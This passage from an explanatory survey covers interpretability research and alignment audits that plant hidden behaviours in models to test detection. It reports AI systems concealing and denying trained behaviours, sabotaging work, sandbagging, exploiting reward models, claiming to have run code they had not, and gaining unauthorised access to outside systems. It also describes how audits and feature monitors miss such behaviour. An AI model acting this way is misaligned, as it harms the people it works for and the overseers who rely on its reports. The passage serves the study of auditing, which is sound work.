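To see how often this happens, McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of predictions on which the head had the largest effect. These predictions account for half of the head's total benefit to the model. In 80% of the sample, all three steps were visible, meaning that a token from the text was among the model's ten most likely predictions before the head acted, was one of the two tokens the head attended to most, and was one of the ten whose scores the head lowered most.

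The team also used the head's weights alone, without running any text, to calculate which tokens' scores it would lower if it attended to a single token. For 84.70% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, the token itself was among the ten whose scores fell most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". Results on web text were similar. In 78.24% of cases where the head gave a token more than a tenth of its attention, that token was among the ten it suppressed most.

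The other calculation tested which token the head would attend to if the model were predicting one particular token and nothing else. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, it was the predicted token. GPT-2 uses the same numbers to represent a token as an input and to predict it as an output, so a head that looked for tokens similar to the current one might also pass this test. But the match was much weaker when the team replaced the prediction with the model's early representation of the token as an input, so L10H7 does seem to respond to predictions.

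### How much of the head this explains

Both calculations use idealised inputs, so they don't show how much of the head's behaviour on real text is copy suppression. To measure this, the team designed an ablation that removes everything the head does except copy suppression. A head's output is a sum of contributions from the tokens it attends to. The ablation keeps only the contributions from the 5% of tokens in the text that the model is predicting most strongly, and only the part of each that lowers that token's own score. It replaces the rest with averages.

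The team then compared the model's predictions with and without the ablation. If p is the normal probability of a possible next token and q is its probability under an ablation, the difference between the two sets of predictions is

D = Σ p · log(p/q)

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. This quantity is called the *KL divergence*, and it is zero when the predictions are identical. The share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains is

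effect explained = 1 − D_kept / D_ablated

where D_kept is the average divergence when only copy suppression remains, and D_ablated is the average when the team replaces the head's whole direct contribution with its average. Suppose removing the whole contribution gives a divergence of 0.10, and removing everything except copy suppression gives 0.02. Copy suppression then explains 80% of the effect.

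The ablation preserved 76.9% of L10H7's effect, and 88.1% for the 1% of predictions that depend most on the head. No other head in the last three layers scored as high, but the same kinds of ablation also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads. This makes 76.9% less impressive than it would be if the typical head scored close to zero.

The figure also depends on the measure. Copy suppression preserved 82% of the head's net effect on the model's error on the correct next token, but only 45% when increases and decreases in error could not cancel out. Cancellation matters a lot because L10H7 makes the model's predictions worse almost as often as it makes them better.

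Some of the remaining 23.1% may be a broader form of the same behaviour. In a passage about private "prisons", for example, the head suppressed "prison" more than "prisons". When the head attended strongly to a token, 42% of the time that token was among the ten most suppressed but not the most suppressed. In 90% of these cases, the most suppressed token was a related form, such as a singular, a different capitalisation or another word with the same root. The ablation keeps only the effect along the direction of the original token, so it removes some of the suppression of related forms. McDougall and colleagues suggest that "semantic copy suppression" may be a better description.

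The head's trigger is less well understood than its effect. In a stricter test, McDougall and colleagues recalculated the head's attention using only the model's predictions of the tokens in the text, which preserved just 25% of the effect. Adding related words and fitting a correction for each token raised the figure to 61%. Some other information must therefore influence the head's attention, and they do not explain exactly when or how strongly copy suppression occurs. I think the evidence supports saying that the head mainly suppresses copying, but not that it does nothing else.

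The label also helps explain self-repair, which can make an ablated component look unimportant. If the name movers stop predicting "Mary", L10H7 has less to suppress, so it lowers the score for "Mary" by less. After the team ablated the three name movers, L10H7 and the other negative name mover together accounted for 39% of the compensation by later parts of the model. The backup name movers instead copy names, and they attend more to "Mary" when the name movers no longer predict that name.

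### Heads with several jobs

Unlike L10H7, most heads probably don't have one main role. One head in a small attention-only model behaves like a previous-token head in one part of a prompt and like an induction head in another. When researchers sorted about five million of its attention patterns from 5,000 ordinary prompts, they found many more behaviours, whereas studying L10H7 on broad text had unified its labels.

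Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, describe heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "first" into "second". They found them in models with 31 million to 12 billion weights. A head counts as a successor head if it favours the next item over every other item in the same sequence for more than half of a set of tokens that includes numbers, days, months and letters. This definition doesn't cover what else the head does, and Gould and colleagues found that successor heads perform other tasks too. A reader could easily mistake the label, which accurately describes one task, for a full description of the head.

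*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) estimates that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small are polysemantic, meaning they have several unrelated roles. The figure is rough because it comes from people reading the sparse autoencoder features most closely tied to each head. In another case, earlier work had described an early-layer head as computing the width of a line of text by counting characters. In 2026, researchers using a new tool for browsing attention patterns reported on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread that this head is polysemantic.

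### Three accounts of the same small network

Broad text was what L10H7's earlier labels lacked. In another case, researchers already had every possible input and still disagreed about how the network worked. The networks in question learn to multiply elements of a *group*. A group is a set whose elements combine in pairs to give another element of the set, with one element that changes nothing and an inverse that undoes each element. (The grouping of a longer combination must not matter either.)

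The network's task is to find the single rearrangement of a row of cards that has the same effect as two rearrangements done in sequence. For example, swapping the first and third cards in the row 1 2 3 4 gives 3 2 1 4, and reversing the row then gives 4 1 2 3. The order matters, because reversing first and swapping second gives 2 3 4 1. With five cards there are 120 rearrangements, which form a group called S5, and 14,400 ordered pairs. The network receives an arbitrary code for each rearrangement and has to learn the group's structure from examples.

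The networks have a single layer of neurons. For inputs x and y, each neuron computes

activation = max(0, l(x) + r(y))

where l and r are lists of numbers that the neuron has learned, one number for each possible input. The activation then raises or lowers the score of each possible answer z. The right answer is xy, the combination of x and y.

#### Matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network works with matrices. Mathematicians can assign a matrix ρ(g) to each element g of a group so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. This is called a *representation*. The proposed algorithm is:

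1. Convert x and y into the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(xy).
3. Score each possible answer z by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹), where z⁻¹ undoes z.

If z is the right answer, undoing it puts every card back in its place, and the trace is at its largest. For one representation that the S5 network used, the trace is one less than the number of cards back in place, so it is 4 for the right answer and at most 2 for any other.

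The evidence for the account looked strong. Traces from two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores. The same two representations appeared in the weights, and removing what counted as noise under the account did not hurt performance and often improved it.

#### Cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network and argued instead that its neurons track *cosets*. A subgroup is a smaller group inside the full one, such as the rearrangements that leave card 5 where it is. Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed rearrangement gives a coset, such as the rearrangements that put card 5 first.

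A neuron can help to test whether card 5 ends up first. This happens only if the first rearrangement moves card 5 to some position and the second moves whatever is in that position to the front. The neuron can use these numbers:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added if the first rearrangement moves card 5 here | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Added if the second moves the card here to the front | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

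If the two positions match, the numbers cancel and the neuron does not fire. If the first rearrangement moves card 5 to position 2 and the second brings forward the card in position 4, the sum is 4 and the neuron fires, which shows that card 5 is not first. In the opposite case the sum is −4, so this neuron does not fire even though card 5 is not first, but a second neuron with the signs reversed does. The 25 combinations of a card and a position are together enough to identify any rearrangement.

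Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on the equivalent task with six cards. For more than 99.2% of the neurons, knowing the coset made the learned numbers more predictable. Removing the other neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks. The team also changed the neurons so that negative sums counted as positive, which should help if neurons detect mismatches. The networks' error fell, as the coset account predicts.

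They found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the simplest representation, where each matrix is 1 or −1. They also showed mathematically that a network that counts shared cosets can produce scores that correlate with the traces. Much of the earlier evidence was therefore consistent with both accounts.

#### What both accounts had missed

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly. Every network they examined had both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern. But neither team had explained how the neurons work together.

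The missing structure was a small set of vectors. The main S5 example has five, one for each card, evenly spaced in four dimensions. With four cards, the vectors point to the corners of a tetrahedron. Multiplying the vectors by ρ(g) rearranges them the same way g rearranges the cards. Each neuron corresponds to an ordered pair of vectors, so a complete circuit for the S5 example needs at least 5² = 25 neurons.

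This explains both earlier observations. A neuron's numbers come from the matrices, which is the pattern Chughtai and colleagues noticed. All rearrangements that send a given vector to the same place form a coset, and they give the neuron the same number. The vectors also explain why networks in the 2023 study learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size. The one learned less often needs at least ten vectors, and so at least 100 neurons.

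The neurons in a complete circuit also combine symmetrically, so the score they give to an answer z depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which measures how z differs from the right answer. If a perfect version of the circuit gets one pair of inputs right, it must therefore get all 14,400 pairs right.

### From an explanation to a proof

Interventions had not been enough to choose between the accounts. Wu and colleagues repeated the coset experiments on a network that the coset account could not describe, and the results went in the same direction as before. So they needed a test that an incomplete explanation would probably fail.

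They used *compact proofs*, a method that Gross, Agrawal and colleagues introduced in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Running a small network on every input proves how accurate it is, and takes no understanding of the network. Someone who does understand it should be able to prove nearly the same thing with fewer calculations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to assess how accurate and how simple an explanation is.

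For a group network, the proof works as follows:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. For each pair of inputs, calculate a margin m(x, y), which is the least by which the right answer beats every other answer in the idealised network.
3. Calculate a limit e(x, y) on how much of this lead the differences between the real and idealised networks could remove.
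4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than the limit.

If |G| is the number of elements in the group, then

accuracy ≥ (number of pairs with m(x, y) > e(x, y)) / |G|²

Suppose the right answer leads by 10 in the idealised network. If the differences between the idealised and real networks can reduce that lead by at most 7, the real network must also give the right answer. If they might reduce it by 12, the pair doesn't count, even though the real network may well get it right. A wrong explanation makes this limit large and the guarantee weak, but it cannot make the guarantee false, because the program checks the idealised network against the real weights.

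The symmetry saves time in the second step, since one run of the idealised network gives the margin for every pair. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5 and applied the proof to each. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks. The coset account guaranteed 0% for every network, because it left too much about the weights undetermined. The matrix account gave no useful bound either, since it did not explain how the neurons carry out the multiplication.

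The other 55 networks are less well explained. When Wu and colleagues inspected the weights, they found that 45 networks did not fit their account, so about ten fitted it but had a guarantee below 95%. In some of the 45, certain pairs of vectors had no neuron. In others, a quantity that should have been the same throughout a circuit varied from neuron to neuron, and these networks also had higher error, perhaps because training had settled on a poorer solution. The average guarantee was 91.7% for the 55 networks that fitted the account and 50.4% for all 100, so the guarantee for the 45 that did not fit must have averaged close to zero.

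Running every input had already shown that the networks were accurate, so the proofs are useful as tests of the explanation. All 100 networks passed the looser tests of the earlier accounts, and Wu and colleagues say they found the gaps in their own account by trying and failing to prove bounds. However, a failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the explanation may be correct but incomplete, or the researchers may have translated it into a proof too cautiously.

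Later work has added to both of the earlier accounts. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) extends the coset account to clock arithmetic, where networks often use sets that only roughly resemble cosets. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that, for any finite group, training drives each neuron towards a single basic representation, together with any mirror image it has. Each neuron then uses only a simple slice of the matrices, much as in the account by Wu and colleagues. The theorem does not directly cover the networks in the dispute, because its neurons square their inputs instead of setting negative sums to zero.

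### Proofs for larger models

Gross and colleagues had already identified the main obstacle to scaling up. They studied 151 tiny transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63 by attending most to that number and copying it. The table compares three proofs of the transformers' accuracy, with the number of arithmetic operations rounded to a power of two.

| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
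|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Split the network into three paths and check each one | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also use an account of how the paths work | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs lose accuracy because the explanation does not cover everything in the weights. The rest looks like noise, and a proof has to allow for the most damage that noise could do. In a network with many parts, these worst cases compound until the guarantee is worthless, even if the actual noise is small.

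*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tries to remove another obstacle, which is that researchers have had to write each proof by hand. It shows how to construct one from a *crosscoder*, a kind of sparse autoencoder that uses one set of features for many layers at once. The method keeps track of the largest possible error at each layer:

error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error from that layer

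where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 at every layer, an error of 0.01 could grow to about 10 after ten layers. The main experiments used a model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. The bounds were useful for a single layer of neurons but not for the whole model.

Part of the error arises because the proof treats each neuron as responding only to its strongest feature. In an ordinary crosscoder, that feature supplied 30% of a neuron's input on average. Adding a penalty in training raised this to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. This makes the model easier to describe one feature at a time, but it has not yet produced a useful guarantee for the whole model.

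Other recent work proves claims that hold only near particular inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, found circuits in image models and proved that each circuit's output stays within a set distance of the full model's for every input in a region around given images. Circuits they chose by testing samples could stop matching the model after a tiny change to the image.

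Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove limits on how far a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can differ from a language model's activations when someone rewords a sentence. In one example, replacing a word with a synonym changed the leading features from the "pathogen" sense of "culture" to the "workplace" sense, so a monitor that read those features would have let a dangerous request through. For GPT-2, the proved limits were much looser in later layers. Retraining one autoencoder to tighten its proved limit reduced that limit by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 strongest features were certain to remain among the strongest after rewording. The proofs treat each layer separately because current verification programs cannot track a set of inputs through the whole model.

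A proof of this kind can also distinguish two components that share a label. Wang and colleagues had labelled heads 0.1 and 0.10 in GPT-2 small as duplicate-token heads, which attend to an earlier copy of the current token. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested both heads on 60 new prompts with a repeated name. Head 0.10 behaved as its label implies on all 60, and head 0.1 did so on 36. The team then tried to prove that each head would still attend most to the same token if the numbers representing the input changed by up to 0.0005. They succeeded on all 60 prompts for head 0.10 and on only one for head 0.1.

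The method may be too cautious, so head 0.1's attention may stay in place even though the proofs failed. The changes are also tiny. The team estimates that even changes two to four times as large would be only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the guarantee for head 0.10 does not cover replacing a single word. In GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million weights, the method certified 41.1% of cases and took about 45 minutes per input. Beyond the first layer, it also relies on sampled estimates of some errors, with a safety margin added, so those results are not strict proofs.

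## How does audit effort change the chance of finding a hidden behaviour?

An *alignment audit* checks a whole model for hidden or unintended behaviour, whereas the studies described so far examine what a component does. If the auditor finds nothing, the model may be harmless, or the auditor may have missed something. To measure how often auditors miss things, researchers train a known behaviour into a model and give the model to an auditor who does not know what the behaviour is.

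### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 hidden behaviours in 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, with four models for each behaviour. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation, while others need a particular context. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else.

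Of the four models for each behaviour, two learned it from 3,000 example conversations, mixed with as many ordinary ones, and two learned it from 40,000 invented documents describing a model that behaves this way. Sheshadri and colleagues report in a post about the project that, when asked, the document-trained models admitted to the behaviour on about 51% of test prompts and the conversation-trained ones on about 9%. The team therefore trained every model not to admit to it. The weaker form of this training gave the model answers to imitate that didn't reveal the behaviour, and the stronger form also penalised confessions.

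The auditor was an *investigator agent*, a language model that conducts an audit by itself with a set of tools. A run has three steps:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, questions the target and uses any extra tool it has.
2. After writing 25,000 tokens, it lists ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.
3. Another language model checks the guesses. The run succeeds if any of the ten matches the planted behaviour.

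The team ran the agent 16 times on each target with each of 13 tool sets, so the overall rate for each set comes from 896 runs.

*Black-box* tools use only the target's inputs and outputs. Prefilling lets the agent write the first words of the target's reply, user sampling makes the target write the user's next message, and text completion makes the target continue raw text. *White-box* tools read or change the target's activations. The team also made "scaffolded" versions of the three black-box tools, in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs them through the target and returns the results together.

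| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The 25,000-token limit excludes tool output, so an agent with a scaffolded tool saw many more of the target's responses under the same limit. Some of the improvement may come from this extra searching.

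Success depended about as much on the type of target as on the tool. Averaged over all the tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with weaker concealment training, and in 22.2% on conversation-trained models with stronger concealment training. With scaffolded text completion, they succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two document-trained groups. The tool's overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of about 31% on the two conversation-trained groups. On the hardest group, agents did worse with nine of the 12 added tools than with chat alone, and no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over chat.

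These rates measure how often the agent finds a planted behaviour. They provide little information about false alarms, because every target had a planted behaviour and the agent was not penalised for the nine wrong guesses in a successful list.

### Where looking inside the model helped

The white-box tools helped most on the easiest group of targets, where the five tools averaged a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. They made almost no difference on conversation-trained models with the weaker concealment training. On both groups with the stronger concealment training, they lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points.

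One planted behaviour is scepticism about AI regulation, which appears only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. On the easiest version of this target, the chat-only agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs. The team then gave agents a list of sparse autoencoder features. To make it, they ran 50 general questions through the target, recorded the 50 strongest features on each token, and discarded syntax features and any token whose features had no common theme. The remaining features included ones for AI governance and criticism of government. Agents with this list asked the target about AI policy, noticed the bias, and named it in eight of 16 runs.

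That is a large improvement, but other tools did better on the same target. Agents succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to describe activations in words. They succeeded in 15 with each of scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion, neither of which needs access to the target's internals.

No white-box tool helped with the model that praises Anthropic's researchers. Scaffolded user sampling raised detection to 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one, both with the weaker concealment training. When the target had to write the user's part, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agents then compared how it replied to people from different companies and found the favouritism. The 50 general questions used with the white-box tools did not mention an employer, which may be why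 the activations did not reveal the behaviour.

### Why good evidence did not become a correct verdict

Some tools produced relevant evidence that did not help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap" and give three explanations for it.

Although text completion was useful, agents never used it in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Where the scaffolded version of text completion reliably revealed a behaviour in document-trained models, agents with the ordinary version found that behaviour in only about 15% of runs. When agents used prefilling, they often started the target's reply with words it would probably have produced anyway.

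Other tools distracted the agents. Steering towards honesty adds a direction to the target's activations, calculated from the difference between an honest and a deceptive answer. The steered models often produced descriptions of faults they did not have, and the agents used their budget to investigate these. Petri caused a similar problem. It runs a model through prepared scenarios, many of them opportunities for sabotage, and gives the agent summaries of the most worrying conversations. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. In half of these runs, the agents used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents with chat alone almost never raised.

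The remaining explanation is that agents saw the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One target hard-codes the expected test answers to a programming problem instead of solving it. Its autoencoder features included one for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Another becomes more and more cheerful as a conversation continues. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agents reported it as sycophancy.

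Someone who already knows the planted behaviour can easily see that a feature about programming tests is relevant. An auditor has to think of that hypothesis first, among many others that would fit the same feature. Tests therefore overestimate how much a tool will help in a real audit when the judge knows the planted behaviour and looks for signs of it in the tool's output.

### The arithmetic of repeated runs

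The simplest way to put more effort into an audit is to run the agent again. If each of n independent runs finds the behaviour with probability p, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. The same formula gives the chance that a worthless label passes by luck, but here extra attempts help the investigator. With p = 0.355, the rate for chat alone, at least one of five runs would succeed 89% of the time.

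That calculation assumes all targets are equally difficult. The table compares it with two other cases that have the same average of 35.5% for a single run.

| Runs per target | Every target has p = 0.355 | A quarter have p = 0.94, the rest 0.16 | Half have p = 0.71, the rest 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.5% | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| 2 | 58% | 47% | 46% |
| 5 | 89% | 69% | 50% |
| 16 | 99.9% | 95% | 50% |

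After five runs, the expected share of behaviours found is anywhere from 50% to 89%, and we cannot work out where in that range it falls from the average for one run. The share is always highest when all targets are equally difficult. Each further run on the same target adds less than the one before, so high rates on easy targets cannot make up for low rates on hard ones.

AuditBench's planted behaviours vary widely in how easy they are to find. Across the four models, the chat-only agent identified withholding information from users who might harm animals in 60 of 64 runs, but it identified deference to users who are wrong in only 17 of 64. Repeating the audit is therefore quite useful for finding the deference, but it adds almost nothing for the withholding, because a single run usually finds it.

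Failed runs give an auditor limited information about whether a method can ever find a behaviour. If each run has a 17% chance of finding the behaviour, 16 runs will all miss it about 5% of the time. If the chance is 1% per run, all 16 will miss it about 85% of the time, so 16 failures hardly help the auditor distinguish such a behaviour from one the method can never find.

An audit can have no chance of finding a hidden behaviour if its search leaves something out. In July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The scan had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. When the company scanned those in August, it found a fourth incident, which no further search of the original transcripts would have revealed.

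#### Repeating a method or changing it

When one method is unlikely to find a behaviour, a different method may be much more likely to. Agents with Petri's reports did worse overall than agents with chat alone, but they identified deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone. They identified the animal-welfare behaviour in 37 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone.

| Two runs | Animal welfare found | Deference to users found | Average |
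|---|---|---|---|
| Chat alone, twice | 99.6% | 46% | 73% |
| Petri's reports, twice | 82% | 87% | 85% |
| One of each | 97% | 74% | 86% |

Running each method once finds both behaviours fairly often, whereas repeating either method alone is more likely to miss one of them. The method with the lower overall detection rate is still worth including because it fails on different targets.

The differences can be much larger. With chat alone, auditing the regulation-sceptic succeeded in one of 16 runs, and at that rate an auditor would need 25 runs for an 80% chance of finding the behaviour. With autoencoder features, it succeeded in eight of 16, so three runs would be enough. An auditor with the best tools would probably need only one. The figure of 25 is very uncertain because it rests on a single success.

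### Pooling many investigations

The formula gives the chance that at least one report contains the right answer. Five AuditBench runs produce up to 50 guesses, and someone still has to recognise the right one.

Anthropic tested this step with an earlier investigator agent, described in July 2025. The agent investigated a model with a hidden tendency to exploit errors in reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during training. The model had learned 52 habits of this kind, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Anthropic had previously given the model and a sample of its training data to four teams of people who did not know how it was trained. Three of the teams identified the hidden objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues.

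Anthropic's auditing agent found the hidden behaviour in 13% of its runs under realistic conditions. TAO Daily's *Anthropic unveils ‘auditing agents’ to test for AI misalignment* gives a range of 10% to 13%. Agents tended to stick with an early idea, so Anthropic ran many of them in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Each run took three to eight hours, and the combining agent started from ten reports, according to Boyer's (2025) reading group notes, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*.

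If those ten reports came from independent runs, at least one would have been right between 65% and 75% of the time. There was only one target, so differences in difficulty between targets cannot explain the gap between this and 42%. It seems that the combining agent often received the correct answer but chose another. This is plausible because about nine in ten reports were wrong, and a wrong idea that several agents shared could look better supported than a right one that appeared once.

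Pooling still tripled the success rate. But 42% may overstate how often the agent would succeed elsewhere, because Anthropic developed and tested it on the same game. The useful tools also differed from those in AuditBench. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were essential to winning, so AuditBench's ranking of tools may not hold for other targets.

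### Audits with people in charge

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two versions without this training. The saboteurs were "overt", meaning they were not trained to evade audits.

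An internal version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. One of the researchers, who has a similar role in the company's real audits, then had two hours to decide which of five models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each of the others.

The automated part alone would have caught only one of the three. Its summaries and scores of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but this evidence was lost when the software combined thousands of transcripts into a report and a set of averages. For example, if ten of 2,100 transcripts scored 10 for misbehaviour instead of 2, the average would rise by less than 0.04. The two harmless models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made such small differences harder to see. The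 auditor succeeded by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

More transcripts would not necessarily have helped the software. If the share of incriminating transcripts stays the same, a larger audit produces more of them but leaves the average unchanged. The extra transcripts are useful to a person who reads from the top of the list.

The test was easier than a real audit in several ways. The auditor knew that he was looking for saboteurs, and the models also sabotaged some coding tasks that had nothing to do with Anthropic. Treutlein and colleagues expect models to be much harder to catch if their sabotage looks like honest mistakes, because no single transcript would then be incriminating.

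*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder task, in which auditors had to detect sandbagging (concealing a capability during a test). One team trained five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and another team had to say which ones did. The other three were harmless but could have odd habits that were likely to mislead the auditors.

| Stage | Time | Access | Outcome |
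|---|---|---|---|
| Practice game with simpler models | 40 person-hours | Prompts and transcripts | One of two sandbaggers missed |
| Main game, first phase | 160 person-hours | Prompts, transcripts and activations | One of five models classified correctly |
| Main game, second phase | 80 more person-hours | The auditors could also train the models | Two of five classified correctly |

Guessing at random would classify half of the models correctly on average, so 240 hours of work produced a result slightly below chance. Most of the errors were false alarms. In the first phase, the auditors missed one sandbagger and wrongly labelled all three harmless models as sandbaggers. In the second phase, they were also able to train the models, which gave them the evidence to identify the sandbagger they had missed. They received the extra hours and the new access together, so the game's results cannot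 separate the two effects, but Taylor and colleagues credit the access.

One individual and one team carried out these two audits on ten models in total, which is far too small a sample to estimate detection rates. The audits do show that hours are a poor measure of how demanding an audit was, since two hours were enough for models whose behaviour was barely hidden, but 240 were not enough for models built to fool the auditors.

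The sandbagging result also shows that more searching can produce more false alarms, which AuditBench does not measure. An auditor who keeps testing a harmless model will eventually see something strange. If a harmless model has a 5% chance of producing a suspicious result in each of 20 independent tests, and one such result is enough to flag it, it has a 64% chance of being flagged. A rise in detections therefore shows better auditing only if the auditor checks that false alarms have not risen too.

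### Studies that vary the budget

AuditBench's agents always wrote 25,000 tokens, and the audits by people each had a fixed time limit. Few studies vary the budget and measure how the chance of success changes. One is Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026), *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, which concerns behaviours that nobody had planted. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The researchers identified four behaviours behind the incident and had an auditing agent try to provoke each one in GLM 5.2, a publicly available model.

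In each trial, the auditor invented a scenario and simulated the target's surroundings while it worked, and a separate model judged whether the behaviour had occurred. The auditor provoked all four behaviours, but the number of trials it needed varied greatly. The rarest behaviour, asking other agents for help through shared infrastructure, accounted for most of the total cost.

This follows from the formula. Solving it for n gives the number of independent trials needed for an 80% chance of at least one success:

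n = log(0.2) / log(1 − p)

An audit needs 16 independent trials for an 80% chance of seeing, at least once, a behaviour that appears in 10% of trials. It needs 161 if the behaviour appears in 1% of trials, and 1,609 if it appears in 0.1%. Each tenfold fall in the rate multiplies the number of trials by about ten, so finding one rare behaviour can take more trials than finding all the common ones together.

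Slocum and colleagues then ran the trials in waves so that the auditor could learn from its failures. After each wave, another agent reviewed it and suggested new ideas for the next. This reduced the compute needed for an 80% chance of finding the rarest behaviour by a factor of 2.2. Independent trials would need a success rate of about 2.2% instead of 1% to save as much. Trials in later waves depend on earlier ones, so the simple formula does not apply to them.

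This experiment tests only part of what an audit involves. The auditor was given a description of each behaviour in advance, whereas AuditBench's agents had to work out what was wrong. Slocum and colleagues say that standard tests do not look for most of these behaviours, and that researchers are not good at anticipating which ones will matter. A larger budget raises the chance of provoking a behaviour on the list, but does not help the auditor find behaviours that nobody thought to include.

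### Planted and natural behaviours

It is unclear how well results on planted behaviours carry over to behaviours that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research showing that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. Planted behaviours may therefore be easier to find than natural ones, which could be spread more widely. According to Boyer's notes, Anthropic's 2025 agent found that real models would generate harmful content but missed subtler behaviours such as blackmail, which fits this concern.

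Attempts to plant a behaviour in a model can also fail. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models built on the smaller Qwen3-14B. Only seven clearly showed their planted behaviour by criteria fixed in advance, so an auditor who finds nothing in one of the other six may still have done a good job. The main AuditBench results come from the Llama models, all of which showed their planted behaviour more often than the original Llama did.

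Some AuditBench models had a behaviour that the team had not meant to plant. After the first round of experiments, the team scanned 11,060 audit transcripts for unplanted behaviours. In 20.3% of them, the target had continued past its own reply and invented the user's next message. A mistake in the data for the stronger concealment training had caused this: an average of 11.2% of the examples contained a user's message in place of the model's. The team corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment. The original success rates could not have revealed the problem because they counted only guesses that matched the planted behaviour.

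Kane and colleagues also studied natural behaviours, with a method that spends effort on training instead of conversation. They train the model on a few hundred blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but update only a small fraction of the trainable weights. A model that already has the tendency should pick it up more easily than one that does not. The result is

recovered elicitability = behaviour score with a fraction of the weights trained / behaviour score with all of them trained

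Qwen3.6-35B, an open model from Alibaba, sometimes claims to have run code that it has not run. Kane and colleagues saw no sign of this with their own test prompts, and other researchers had found it only through a large automated search over prompts. With 5% of the weights trained, the ratio was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was 0.00 for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that the large search had not found in the model.

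In a separate test with planted behaviours, Kane and colleagues tried ten standard ways of tricking a model into revealing a hidden behaviour and collected 100 responses from each. They could not distinguish models with a hidden behaviour from models without one using these 1,000 responses per model, but they could by partially training the same models.

The method requires access to train the model and examples of the suspected behaviour, so it can only test for behaviours that auditors already suspect. It also does not reveal when the behaviour appears. The result depends on the fraction of weights trained, because the model learns nothing if the fraction is too small and every model learns the behaviour if it is too large. Kane and colleagues have not yet measured how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm.

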